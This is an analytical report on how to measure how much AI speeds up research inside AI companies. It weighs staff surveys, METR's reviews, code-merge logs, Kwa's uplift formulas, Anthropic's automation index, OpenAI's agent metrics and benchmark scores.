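METR published its results in May and wanted to repeat the survey with the same people and to run it inside major AI companies. It does not appear to have published a second round yet. A repeat in March 2027 would show whether people who forecast 2.5x report it. That would test how well they predict their own answers, though not whether either answer is right. It could also test their memory. If in 2027 they recall an uplift of 1.5x for March 2026, when they reported 2x at the time, the 1.3x they remembered for 2025 may also be too low.

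In July, Kwa cited the survey's uplift of around 2x as one reason to doubt that AI was speeding up only a small amount of unimportant code. He also wrote that self-reports should be discounted, which limits how much the figure supports his argument.

METR came closer to repeating the survey inside an AI company that autumn, when it investigated Anthropic. It had access to the company's internal surveys of self-reported uplift by team and interviewed about 15 key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that staff reported "dramatic uplift" but that their answers were "challenging to interpret". METR considered the answers consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress in capabilities. That is a weak claim, because staff could report the same dramatic gains if the pace had risen by much less.

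METR has also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to imagine working without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8x speed-up over the older model on one task.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), published in November, reports an anonymous survey of 412 people, or 15.8% of one company's employees. Respondents estimated how many colleagues their work would have needed without AI, a question similar to METR's about copies. They also estimated how many hours each AI tool had saved them in the past week, with negative numbers for tools that had lost them time. Asking about colleagues is more concrete than asking about copies of oneself, but the answer depends on how good the colleagues are.

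The same survey asked people whether colleagues had sent them material they suspected AI had written, and how much time they had lost to it. An engineer who produces a ten-page design document in five minutes may sincerely report a large gain in value, unaware that three colleagues each spent an hour finding its flaws.

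## Whom to ask, and who should do the asking

The engineer who wrote that design document in five minutes doesn't know about the three hours her colleagues lost to it, but her manager might. A company can therefore get different answers about uplift depending on whom it asks, even if everyone is honest.

Suppose ten engineers each write three times as many code changes with AI, but the two colleagues who check the changes can handle only 1.5 times as many as before. Each engineer can truthfully report an uplift of 3x. Their manager, who counts the changes that go into use, sees 1.5x. Surveying 100 such engineers instead of ten would give the same 3x, because each would still describe only their own part of the work.

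Managers see how much their team produces, but they can easily misjudge why it changed. Suppose a team ran 10 experiments last March and 30 this March. It also grew from five people to seven, and got enough computing power for each person to run 1.5 times as many experiments. If these effects multiply, they explain a 2.1x rise (1.4 × 1.5). That leaves about 1.4x for AI and anything else that changed, such as longer hours before a launch. A manager who credits AI with the whole threefold rise overstates its effect by a factor of at least two.

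A company's leaders see its budgets and research plan. They may know, for example, whether a model was finished early because of AI or because the company gave it twice the computing power. But they speak for the company to investors, customers and regulators, so any figure they publish has to fit what they have said before.

### Managers, or people who know the definitions?

After its survey of 349 technical workers, METR recommended that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff. It reasoned that they are closer to decisions about what AI tools are worth to the company, so they might give more grounded and less biased answers about value. This was one of METR's most confident recommendations, but METR couldn't test it with the survey. The respondents included 48 founders and managers, but METR couldn't check their answers because it hadn't measured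 anyone's true uplift.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would much rather survey employees who definitely understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting AI than get an unbiased sample. His preference makes sense if most of the error comes from misunderstanding the question. Suppose a survey asks about productivity, meaning serial labor acceleration. Nine in ten employees think it means speed and answer 4x, while the tenth understands the question and answers 1.5x. A random sample of 100 employees will give a precise median of 4x, but it won't measure serial labor acceleration.

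Informed employees may not give independent estimates. Those who follow AI forecasting read many of the same essays and talk to one another, so 20 of them may all be repeating one estimate. Whoever decides who counts as informed can also influence the result. Greenblatt guesses that well-informed Anthropic staff would put the uplift closer to his own figure than to 4x. He may be right, but his expectation is a good reason to choose respondents by a rule that doesn't depend on his judgement or the company's.

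One such rule would be a short test. Before answering the survey, everyone could read about the academic who built a small website with AI and say whether the speed uplift or the value uplift was larger. People can pass whatever they believe about AI. The company could then publish one result for all respondents and another for those who passed.

METR and Greenblatt are worried about different errors, and neither proposal fixes both. A manager may still confuse speed with value, while an engineer who knows every definition still can't see the overall effect of her work. Research managers who pass the test would come closest to addressing both concerns, though a company may have only a few dozen of them.

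Greenblatt wants named leaders to give their reasons along with their estimates, even if the reasons are hard to explain or the company has to redact some of them. A named person has a reputation to lose if the estimate later looks foolish. But a leader's figure may not be independent evidence. If a co-founder reads that staff report 4x, halves that and announces 2x, the public learns how much he trusts the survey but little more about uplift.

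### What executives and employees say in ordinary firms

Ordinary companies use AI far less intensively than AI developers do, but researchers have asked both their executives and their employees the same questions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and about 3,000 American employees. Both groups estimated how AI would affect their own firm over the next three years.

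| Expected effect of AI over three years | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 2.3% higher | 0.9% higher |
| Employment | 1.2% lower | 0.5% higher |

Executives expected a larger future gain in productivity from AI than employees did. But they estimated that AI had raised productivity by only about 0.3% over the previous three years, and employees' estimate was higher. So an AI company couldn't assume that its managers would give higher or lower estimates than its staff.

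The comparison is rough because the two groups come from separate surveys, and part of the difference may be due to the firms they work for. Executives also answered in bands, and the researchers counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%, even if a firm had doubled its productivity. An AI company would need to add answer options for larger gains before it could use these questions.

One executive's answers may also be inconsistent. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 financial executives how much AI had raised output per worker, and how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the employment change from the revenue change gives a second estimate. If AI raised revenue by 1% and employment by 0.4%, revenue per worker rose by about 0.6%.

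For 2025, the direct answers averaged 1.7% in small firms and 2.1% in large ones. The estimate from revenue and employment was 0.6%, about a third as much. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delay, because firms spend time learning to use AI before it brings in revenue. They note that the direct answers for 2025 closely match the indirect estimates for 2026. But the 2026 estimates are forecasts by the same executives, so the match shows only that they expect the revenue to arrive. The executives could also be overestimating the gain in output. Both figures come from their own answers, so neither can settle why the gap exists.

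An AI company could use the same method to find answers worth questioning. It could ask a research manager for her team's overall uplift, and then ask separately how many more experiments the team finished, how many of those experiments changed a decision, and how much the team's staff and computing power grew. If she says 4x but her other answers suggest 1.5x, someone should follow up with her.

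### Following up with interviews

In April 2026, Anthropic had to explain why Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead of earlier models than their trend had suggested. It traced the gains to particular research advances, interviewed the people involved, and concluded that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic considered this its most direct evidence that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but also the evidence it could least support publicly, because the advances are secret. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

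A question about one advance is much easier to answer than a question about a month without AI. The people involved remember where the idea came from, and others can check their account against messages and code. But the people involved have a reason to claim the credit, and they may overlook AI help that came in small amounts over many tasks.

A researcher might test 20 ideas, of which only the last one works. Each test takes five working days by hand, or four with AI, so with AI she makes her discovery after 80 working days instead of 100, about a month sooner. If an interviewer asks whether AI contributed to the idea, she can still truthfully say no. Interviews about breakthroughs will tend to miss this kind of acceleration, though Anthropic's conclusion may still be correct, since the models that staff had then were weaker.

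Anthropic's checks on the early claims about Mythos Preview addressed the opposite error, in which staff had at first overrated the model's real contributions. Anthropic wrote that it understands a contribution better with time, so some revision was to be expected.

Suppose a researcher describes an improvement to a training method and asks the model to try it. Two days later the model reports the improvement, and a colleague announces that the model has made a discovery. The improvement is real, and the model saved the researcher the work of implementing it, but the message history shows that the model didn't supply the idea. Anthropic regarded cases like these as examples of how staff can become much more productive without progress speeding up as much.

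These checks covered only claims in the model's favour, so Anthropic could also draw a random sample of advances for which nobody had credited AI and reconstruct those just as carefully.

Outsiders can interview staff too, as METR did before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Anthropic answered a questionnaire from METR, gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, and let it interview a member of its AI R&D Intel team. METR also had ten working days to test the model. In its tests, Mythos 5.1 fell short of experts on the two evaluations that required the most judgement and open-ended reasoning. The interviewed researcher's impressions pointed to the same weakness.

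That agreement is some evidence, because tests and daily use are prone to different errors. Still, METR spoke to only one person, an employee of the company that built the model. METR also suspected that the 4x uplift staff had reported for Mythos Preview was too high, but it hadn't assessed how Anthropic arrived at that figure and offered no estimate of its own.

### Reasons to answer high and reasons to answer low

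Incentives can affect survey answers even when nobody lies. A researcher who finds speedups of 2x and 4x equally defensible has no record to check, so she may choose the more comfortable number.

A lab employee asked how much AI speeds up her work may have several reasons to give a higher number. She may enjoy using the model, believe in the company's mission or own shares in it. If the form asks for her name, she may not want to stand out as someone who gets little from the company's main product. A manager who argued for a large AI budget has a similar reason to report that it paid off.

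Staff may also have reasons to give a low answer, especially when the question is about replacement. Those who answered the survey on Claude Opus 4.6 knew that their answers could trigger burdensome safeguards. They had a reason to answer "unlikely" if they were eager to release the model, thought the safeguards unnecessary, or didn't want to describe their own job as replaceable.

A company could therefore get a flattering answer about output and a reassuring one about replacement from the same people. Anthropic's results in the spring of 2026 fit this pattern. Research staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while most respondents to a smaller survey doubted that it could soon replace a junior colleague. Both answers may be accurate, since a tool can be extremely useful without being able to do a whole job. But incentives would produce the same pattern,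 so the pattern is poor evidence that the answers are accurate.

Companies also decide which surveys to publish. If one surveys its staff after every model and reports only the results that suit its argument, the published results can mislead as a whole even if each is reported honestly. Announcing the dates and questions in advance would make missing results obvious. Companies do not always act on the incentive to play down AI's abilities, however. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold.

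A company could measure the effect of the survey's title directly by randomly giving half its respondents a form with a neutral title and the other half a form that mentions the safety decision. With 130 respondents, and about a third of the answers outside the range from 2x to 8x, it could estimate the effect to within about 28%. If the two halves gave similar answers, the title would be a minor worry, but there could still be influences that affect both halves equally, such as owning shares in the company.

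### What a better survey would look like

Some improvements cost almost nothing.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Define one quantity and give an example | Respondents answer different questions | They may understand the question and still guess badly |
| Publish the full wording and answer options | Outsiders can't tell what a figure means | Outsiders can criticize a bad question but can't rerun the survey |
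| Survey 100 people or more | A few unusual answers change the result | Most respondents may share the same error |
| Record how long each person has used the model | First impressions count the same as experience | The longest users may be the greatest enthusiasts |

The sample size matters most for numerical answers. If the answers are as widely spread as in the previous example, and their geometric mean is 4x, 16 respondents give a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7x to 5.9x. With 130 respondents, it narrows to between 3.5x and 4.5x. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about how accurately people judge their own uplift, which is probably larger.

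Knowing how long respondents had used the model would have helped readers interpret the March poll on Mythos Preview. Staff first got a version on February 24, so nobody who answered in March had used it for more than about five weeks. Anthropic could have compared people in their first week of use with people in their fifth. Lower answers in the second group would have suggested that excitement about a new tool had raised the 4x figure.

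Surveying individuals misses some of AI's effect on progress, even when the question is well defined. METR points out that the value of each person's work is only a proxy for that effect, because AI can also change how the company is organized or do research autonomously. If agents run experiments overnight and no employee counts the results as her own work, no one's answer will include those experiments.

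Length is another constraint, because definitions, examples and tests all take time to read. The first change METR would make to its own survey is to shorten it.

If a company surveys the same panel of people after each new model, a change in the result can't be due to a change in who answered. A panel can also measure growth in uplift correctly when people misjudge its level. For example, if the true uplift rises from 1.4x to 2.1x and people report 2x and then 3x, both reports are too high, but they still show the correct rise, a factor of 1.5. This works only if people exaggerate by the same factor each time, and they may not, for instance if they read about METR's trials between rounds. Panel members will also leave the company, and the new hires who replace them may never have done the job without AI.

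Panel members could also forecast things the company can count, which would be a stricter test than forecasting their own uplift. Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' forecasts of their firms' sales and employment with the results a year later and found a close match. Research staff could forecast how many experiments their team will finish by June. People who forecast such counts well may still misjudge their uplift, but answers from someone whose forecasts are always three times too high deserve less weight.

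Economists have a standard way to carry out METR's suggestion that some respondents actually lose their AI tools for a month. Each person names the smallest payment she would accept for a month without AI. The organizer then draws a random amount, say between $0 and $10,000. If the amount is at least as high as her minimum, she receives it and gives up AI for the month. Otherwise she keeps AI and receives nothing.

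She does best by asking for her true minimum. Suppose that is $5,000. If she asks for $8,000 and the price comes out at $6,000, she misses a deal that would have left her $1,000 better off. If she asks for $3,000 and the price comes out at $4,000, she has to give up AI for $1,000 less than it is worth to her.

This discourages careless answers, but it measures what AI is worth to the employee, including how much more pleasant it makes her work. It also produces a small experiment, since the company can compare what people achieve with and without AI during the month. But anyone who asks for more than $10,000 is certain to keep AI, so the experiment would leave out the people who value it most, much as METR's second trial lost many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most.

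### An outside administrator

Someone outside the company could promise staff that their employer won't see individual answers, ask the same questions at several companies, and commit to publishing the results whatever they are. Even anonymous answers may be easy to recognize in a team of five, though. The outsider would also still need the company's cooperation, because the company has the reliable list of AI researchers that the survey requires. Without such a list, impostors could respond. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which impostors made up more than 80% of some paid online samples, and they recruited their American and British executives by telephone to confirm who they were.

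The company may also control what the outsider can publish, as Anthropic could when METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 survey. That review was also slow. It officially began on March 6, and METR shared a draft with Anthropic on April 14, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR published the review on May 8, a month after Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview.

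A survey with fixed questions and an agreement to publish could be much faster. Part of this arrangement already exists, because Anthropic brings in outside evaluators under the framework it uses to comply with Californian and European rules. When METR investigated the company in the autumn, it could have asked staff its own questions about value and compared their answers with those it got from 349 people elsewhere in the spring.

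## Work records as a check on what staff report

Software companies log the author and date of every change to their code, which provides some evidence of uplift without asking anyone to imagine a month without AI. Anthropic calculated from its logs that its typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

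Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the 8x figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company does not reward people for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code.

Anthropic's essay compares the second quarter with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another, although output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025. The 8x figure is an average across everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few people running many agents could raise it a great deal while most of their colleagues gained much less.

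### From lines of code to research output

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how much more research 8x the code would produce. He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI speeds up nothing except coding. His simplest formula is

U = M^β

Here U is researcher uplift, M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83x. METR used the same square root to illustrate value uplift. The researcher produces eight times the code and the same amount of everything else.

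The result depends heavily on the assumption that coding took half the time. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he said he was substantially uncertain about it. The formula gives 1.9x if coding took 30% of the time, exactly 2x if it took a third, and 3.5x if it took 60%. Time records from before 2025 would help narrow this range, but people who mainly design experiments probably spent much less time coding than people who build training systems.

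Kwa presented the argument as his own opinion, which some of his colleagues at METR dispute. He also said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

### Why substitution hardly matters

The simple formula assumes that people keep spending half their time on code, however fast coding becomes. In practice, that share might rise or fall.

If code and other work are complements, meaning that more of one adds little without more of the other, a researcher whose code now takes minutes to write should spend the time she saves on planning and interpreting experiments. If they are substitutes, meaning that one can replace the other, she should do more coding, because AI makes her most productive there.

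Economists describe these cases with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. Kwa's general formulas are

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8, so each value of σ allows only one value of g. The table applies his results to a 40-hour week that used to contain 20 hours of coding.

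| | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Simple formula (σ = 1) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 23x | 8x | 4.8x |
| Hours of coding | 7 | 20 | 33 |
| Hours of other work | 33 | 20 | 7 |
| Code produced | 8x | 8x | 8x |
| Other work produced | 1.66x | 1x | 0.34x |
| Researcher uplift | 2.75x | 2.83x | 2.91x |

The choice between complements and substitutes has two effects that almost cancel. With complements, extra code is worth less, but people spend so few hours coding that they must have become extremely fast at it to produce eight times as much, which frees a lot of time for other work. With substitutes, extra code is worth more, but people spend most of the week coding, so they needed a much smaller speedup to produce it.

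They nearly cancel because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), where a small change in σ has no effect. At 30x the code, the same formulas would give between 3.5x and 8.5x over the same range of σ.

Extreme complements can't explain the eightfold increase in code in the record. If every unit of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would at most let the researcher spend her whole week on other work. She would do twice as much of that work and so need only twice as much code. At σ = 0.3, matching the record would require coding to be about 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of the week, which Kwa considers implausibly little.

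A count of code is more useful than an estimate of coding speed. If we knew only that AI made coding 8x faster, researcher uplift could be anywhere from 2.2x, if coding and other research work are complements, to 4.5x, if they are substitutes. If people chose sensibly how to spend their time, the count narrows this range because it also reflects those choices.

### When AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code

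An eightfold increase in code is less useful if most of it is low-stakes. A researcher may let an agent write a plotting script unsupervised but check every line of code that controls a large training run. Kwa therefore divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumed a much smaller speedup for high-stakes work, equal to the cube root of the low-stakes speedup.

In the middle case, a researcher used to divide her 20 hours of coding evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code. AI now makes low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. She now spends about 5 hours on low-stakes code and 15 on high-stakes code, and produces 12 times as much of the first and 4 times as much of the second. The average increase is still 8x. But extra plotting scripts can't make up for a shortage of training code, so in the model the value of her code rises only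 6.2x. Her uplift is √6.2, or 2.49x.

Kwa varied the old share of low-stakes coding from 30% to 90% and got uplifts between 2.33x and 2.66x. His appendix appears to combine two incompatible versions of the formula, which agree only when the share is 50%. Using one version throughout gives about 2.40x to 2.76x, so the mistake, if it is one, hardly affects the conclusion.

### Longer code, barely useful code and code for fun

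These estimates all treat a new line of code as equivalent to an old line of the same kind, but an AI may write 200 lines where a person would have written 100. Kwa took a rough correction from METR's early-2025 trial. Ten of the developers in that trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines with it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). The AI models used in the trial are long out of date.

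Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4x as much code. With the split between low-stakes and high-stakes code, this one modest correction lowers Kwa's uplift estimate to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this, because of when the increase happened. Code per person was 2.5x the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8x and then 8x in the next two quarters. By his account, newer models are not much wordier. Even if the first 2.5x was all padding, code would still have grown 3.2x since then, which the simple formula converts to an uplift of 1.8x. However, people who merge that much code may stop reading it, and then they wouldn't trim the padding.

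Some of the new code also goes into "Cadillac tasks". Kwa argues that even this code has a minimum value, because most people get less than a 25x speedup on it. Someone who spends an hour on a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand presumably thinks the tool is worth at least an hour of ordinary work, so each of those 25 hours is worth at least 4% of an ordinary hour. This minimum is very low, and it doesn't hold if people build the tool for fun.

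Enjoyment is a problem because it affects how people spend their time, and the calculation uses that as evidence of what is valuable. A researcher who likes working with agents might code for 30 hours a week when 20 would be best. If AI makes her coding 5.3 times as fast, she produces 8x the old amount of code but only half as much other work, such as thinking through experiments. The simple formula now gives √(8 × 0.5), or 2x, but the code log looks the same as it did at 2.83x because it doesn't record the other work.

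Nate Rush, also at METR, considers such limits more serious than Kwa does. In a comment that Kwa published with his argument, Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5x as wordy and that about half of it might be of very low value. Dividing 8 by 1.5 and then by 2 leaves about 2.7x as much real code and an uplift of 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x in April. Rush was also more suspicious than Kwa about who is counted in the average. If occasional coders stop contributing, they drop out of the count, and code per contributor rises without anyone writing more. Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

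Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone. He thinks the figure could fall below 2x only if verbosity, useless code or irrational use of time had very large effects and AI helped little with other work. The correction for verbosity suggests that smaller effects would be enough. Anthropic could settle part of this by measuring how much merged code it later deletes or never runs, and how its staff now divide their week.

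### Setting the code log beside the 4x answer

The code log and the staff poll can both be accurate for the second quarter if AI also helps with other work. With 8x the code and twice the other output, the simple formula gives √(8 × 2) = 4x. Kwa also considers smaller gains outside coding. A 1.3x speedup there raises his figure from 2.83x to 3.22x.

But Anthropic polled its researchers in March, so the first-quarter figure of 5.8x is the better match. It implies an uplift of only 2.4x from code. To reach 4x, researchers would have had to produce almost 2.8 times as much of everything else, including planning, reading and discussion. That seems a lot for models whose main strength was carrying out instructions.

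The poll fits the log better if staff answered as if asked about speed. A researcher who still spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and produces 5.8x as much code in that time, does work that would have taken 116 hours by hand. Her other 20 hours bring the total to 136 hours of work, a speed uplift of 3.4x. The first-quarter average includes weeks before staff had Mythos Preview, so the figure for March alone was probably higher. This gives some support to METR's suspicion that people report speed rather than value.

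This comparison can't show whether the 4x answer is exaggerated. If verbosity inflated the code count by the same proportion as optimism inflated the poll, the two figures would still match.

### Anthropic's automation index

Research companies produce more than code. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

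The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. To study which tasks AI might take over, economists often use O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch found O*NET's descriptions too broad for AI research and drew up a more detailed list. According to Envisioning, the list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5.

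| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| 4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises |
| 5, "autonomous" | AI finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person |

Levels 1 and 2 cover smaller amounts of help. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 3 or above in August, and none of the work it measured was at level 5.

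The index doesn't measure uplift. If AI did 26% of a fixed week's work without taking any staff time, and didn't help with the rest, staff would finish in 74% of the time, a speedup of 1.35x. Time spent supervising the AI would lower that speedup, and AI help with the other tasks would raise it.

The steep rise also comes partly from how the scale works. An agent that needs a correction every hour counts as collaborating, but it may count as leading once it needs only one an afternoon. If many tasks are just below that boundary, a moderately better model can move them all across it within a few months, and the index will jump even though people's time savings grow much more gradually.

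Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents and had its own models rate the work, so the models' judgement replaced that of staff. The models don't share an employee's pride in her productivity, but they have to infer what happened from what people wrote. A message such as "Claude ran the whole comparison overnight" may omit the two days a researcher spent deciding what to compare. Anthropic had already found that staff overrated some of Mythos Preview's early contributions. A model that reads their messages will repeat such errors unless other records contradict them.

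Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. People could check the index by rating a random sample of the work the models rated, without knowing which month it came from. If they rated August's work much lower than the models did but agreed with the models about February's, the index would be exaggerating the growth. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index from inside the company, and they could run this test.

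Access to a lab's internal evidence may not be enough to settle how much AI speeds up its research. After its autumn investigation of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, presents records of how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI concluded that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

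Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, though agents rarely did high-level planning. In June, agents had still contributed less effort than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

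These are mostly measures of input. An agent-workday only equals a person's workday if the agent gets as much done, and four agents that try the same fix don't produce four fixes. OpenAI also counted experiments, which are closer to output, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August. But OpenAI noted that computing power had also become more plentiful, so its researchers might have run more experiments even with last year's agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

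The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, the estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

How much time this saves depends on what people do when the agent fails. Suppose 100 tasks would each take three hours by hand. Giving a task to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes, and people redo every failed task from scratch.

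| Agent success rate | Instructing and checking | Redoing failures | Total | Speedup over 300 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 25 hours | 231 hours | 256 hours | 1.2x |
| 46% | 25 hours | 162 hours | 187 hours | 1.6x |

In practice, failed attempts often produce something useful, which would make the speedup larger. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

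Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models efficiently. Staff who work mainly on that code may honestly report a small uplift while colleagues who do other work report a large one.

The median researcher's use had risen to $2,400 a day in October, four times the August figure, and the 90th percentile had reached $23,000. These figures are based on list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own use. A researcher who isn't charged may use $23,000 worth in a day even if she wouldn't spend that much of her team's budget on a day's work.

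OpenAI therefore also asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power in one question and 40% of its headcount in another. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, which is a parallel labor acceleration of 1.67x. The serial acceleration would be lower. Respondents may have assumed they would still have weaker AI, so the full effect of AI could be larger. Even so, 1.67x is modest compared with a fourfold rise in spending, and it comes from people who use the agents all day.

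### Estimates from transcripts

A transcript of someone's session with a coding agent contains the request, the agent's attempts and the person's corrections, none of which a line count records. An analyst or an AI model can use the transcript to estimate how long the job would have taken by hand and compare that with the time the person spent.

METR used such transcripts to estimate that Claude Code made seven of its staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on some tasks. All seven worked for the same organization and could use the same tool, so the wide range suggests that habits matter. But a transcript can't show whether someone would have done the task without AI, or whether the result was useful a week later.

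Transcripts are better at showing whether agents need less help than before. In the June essay, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude again judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

Another Anthropic test shows how much the choice of transcripts matters. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, gave models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic disclosed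 that it picked the first group because the human choices had room for improvement. To estimate how much the model improves research decisions, an analyst would need to know how common each kind of moment is.

Analysts can also use transcripts to estimate the value of work. Anthropic did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by outside users, comparing their tasks with freelance job postings. The estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. Market price is a more useful measure than hours saved, because a client wouldn't pay for 120 hours of work on a website worth only six hours' pay. But nobody posts freelance jobs for deciding which training run to start, so the method works least well for the kind of research this report is mainly about.

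### More activity, less finished software

In ordinary software work, activity can grow much faster than results. GitHub, which stores most of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it recorded 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 average. Few people, if any, think the world's software became 14 times as useful in that time.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI on coding activity, software releases and downloads. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% (2.8x), but releases of finished software rose by only 30% (1.3x), and downloads did not rise correspondingly. A developer in that position could truthfully report writing almost three times as much code, even though she released only 1.3 times as much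 software and her users might notice no difference.

Inside an AI company, merged code is closer to being used than code that has only been written, because someone or something has usually checked it, but it can still end up in a tool that nobody opens. Anthropic has noticed human review becoming a bottleneck as more code moves through the company, and its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. An engineer who adds to that backlog has produced more by almost any count, including her own estimate, even if nobody uses her work.

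AI companies could record how much of an experiment's code is reused and whether the experiment changed the plan for the next model. They can't count downloads for most of their research code because they don't sell it. A researcher might have run 10 experiments a month before AI, six of which changed a decision, and now run 40, nine of which do. She would be running four times as many experiments but getting only 1.5 times as many useful results.

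## Benchmarks and extrapolation from earlier models

Work records always show people and models working together, so an analyst has to guess how much of a change came from the model. A benchmark tests models without people. Every model gets the same tasks under the same rules, and software or another model scores the results. Unlike a staff survey, a benchmark should give nearly the same score if a company repeats it next month, and nobody's memory or enthusiasm can affect the result.

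To estimate from a benchmark score how much a model speeds up research, one also needs to know how often the tested kind of work comes up, how long people would take to do it, and how much checking the model's answers need. A researcher who uses the model every day has at least a rough idea of all three.

### A 52-fold speedup

One task in Anthropic's research suite is to speed up the code that trains a small language model. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported that the model achieved an average speedup of about 52x. Anthropic equates any speedup above 4x with four to eight hours of skilled work, but in the same card it judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

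The two findings are compatible because the 52x figure measures how much faster a program runs, not how much faster a researcher works. If a researcher spends two hours of a 40-hour week speeding up training code and the model does that part instantly, her week's work takes 38 hours, an uplift of 1.05x.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
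| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34x | 52x | over 4x = 4 to 8 hours |
| Speed up a kernel, a small program for an AI chip | 190x | 399x | 200x = 8 hours, 300x = 40 hours |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 21.0 | 30.9 | over 12 = 4 hours |
| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

Equal increases in a speedup score can also represent very different amounts of work. On the kernel task, Anthropic equates a speedup of 4x with one hour of work, 200x with eight hours and 300x with 40, so the last 32 hours raise the speedup by only 50%. That 52x is 13 times the 4x bar therefore doesn't mean it represents 13 times as many hours.

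On the kernel task, changing the tools around the model raised the score about as much as changing the model did. Opus 4.6 scored 427x with an experimental scaffold, higher than Mythos Preview scored with the standard one.

Mythos Preview met every four-hour and eight-hour threshold in the suite and missed only one of the three 40-hour thresholds, the one for the compiler. Anthropic did not run these tests for Mythos 5.1 in September.

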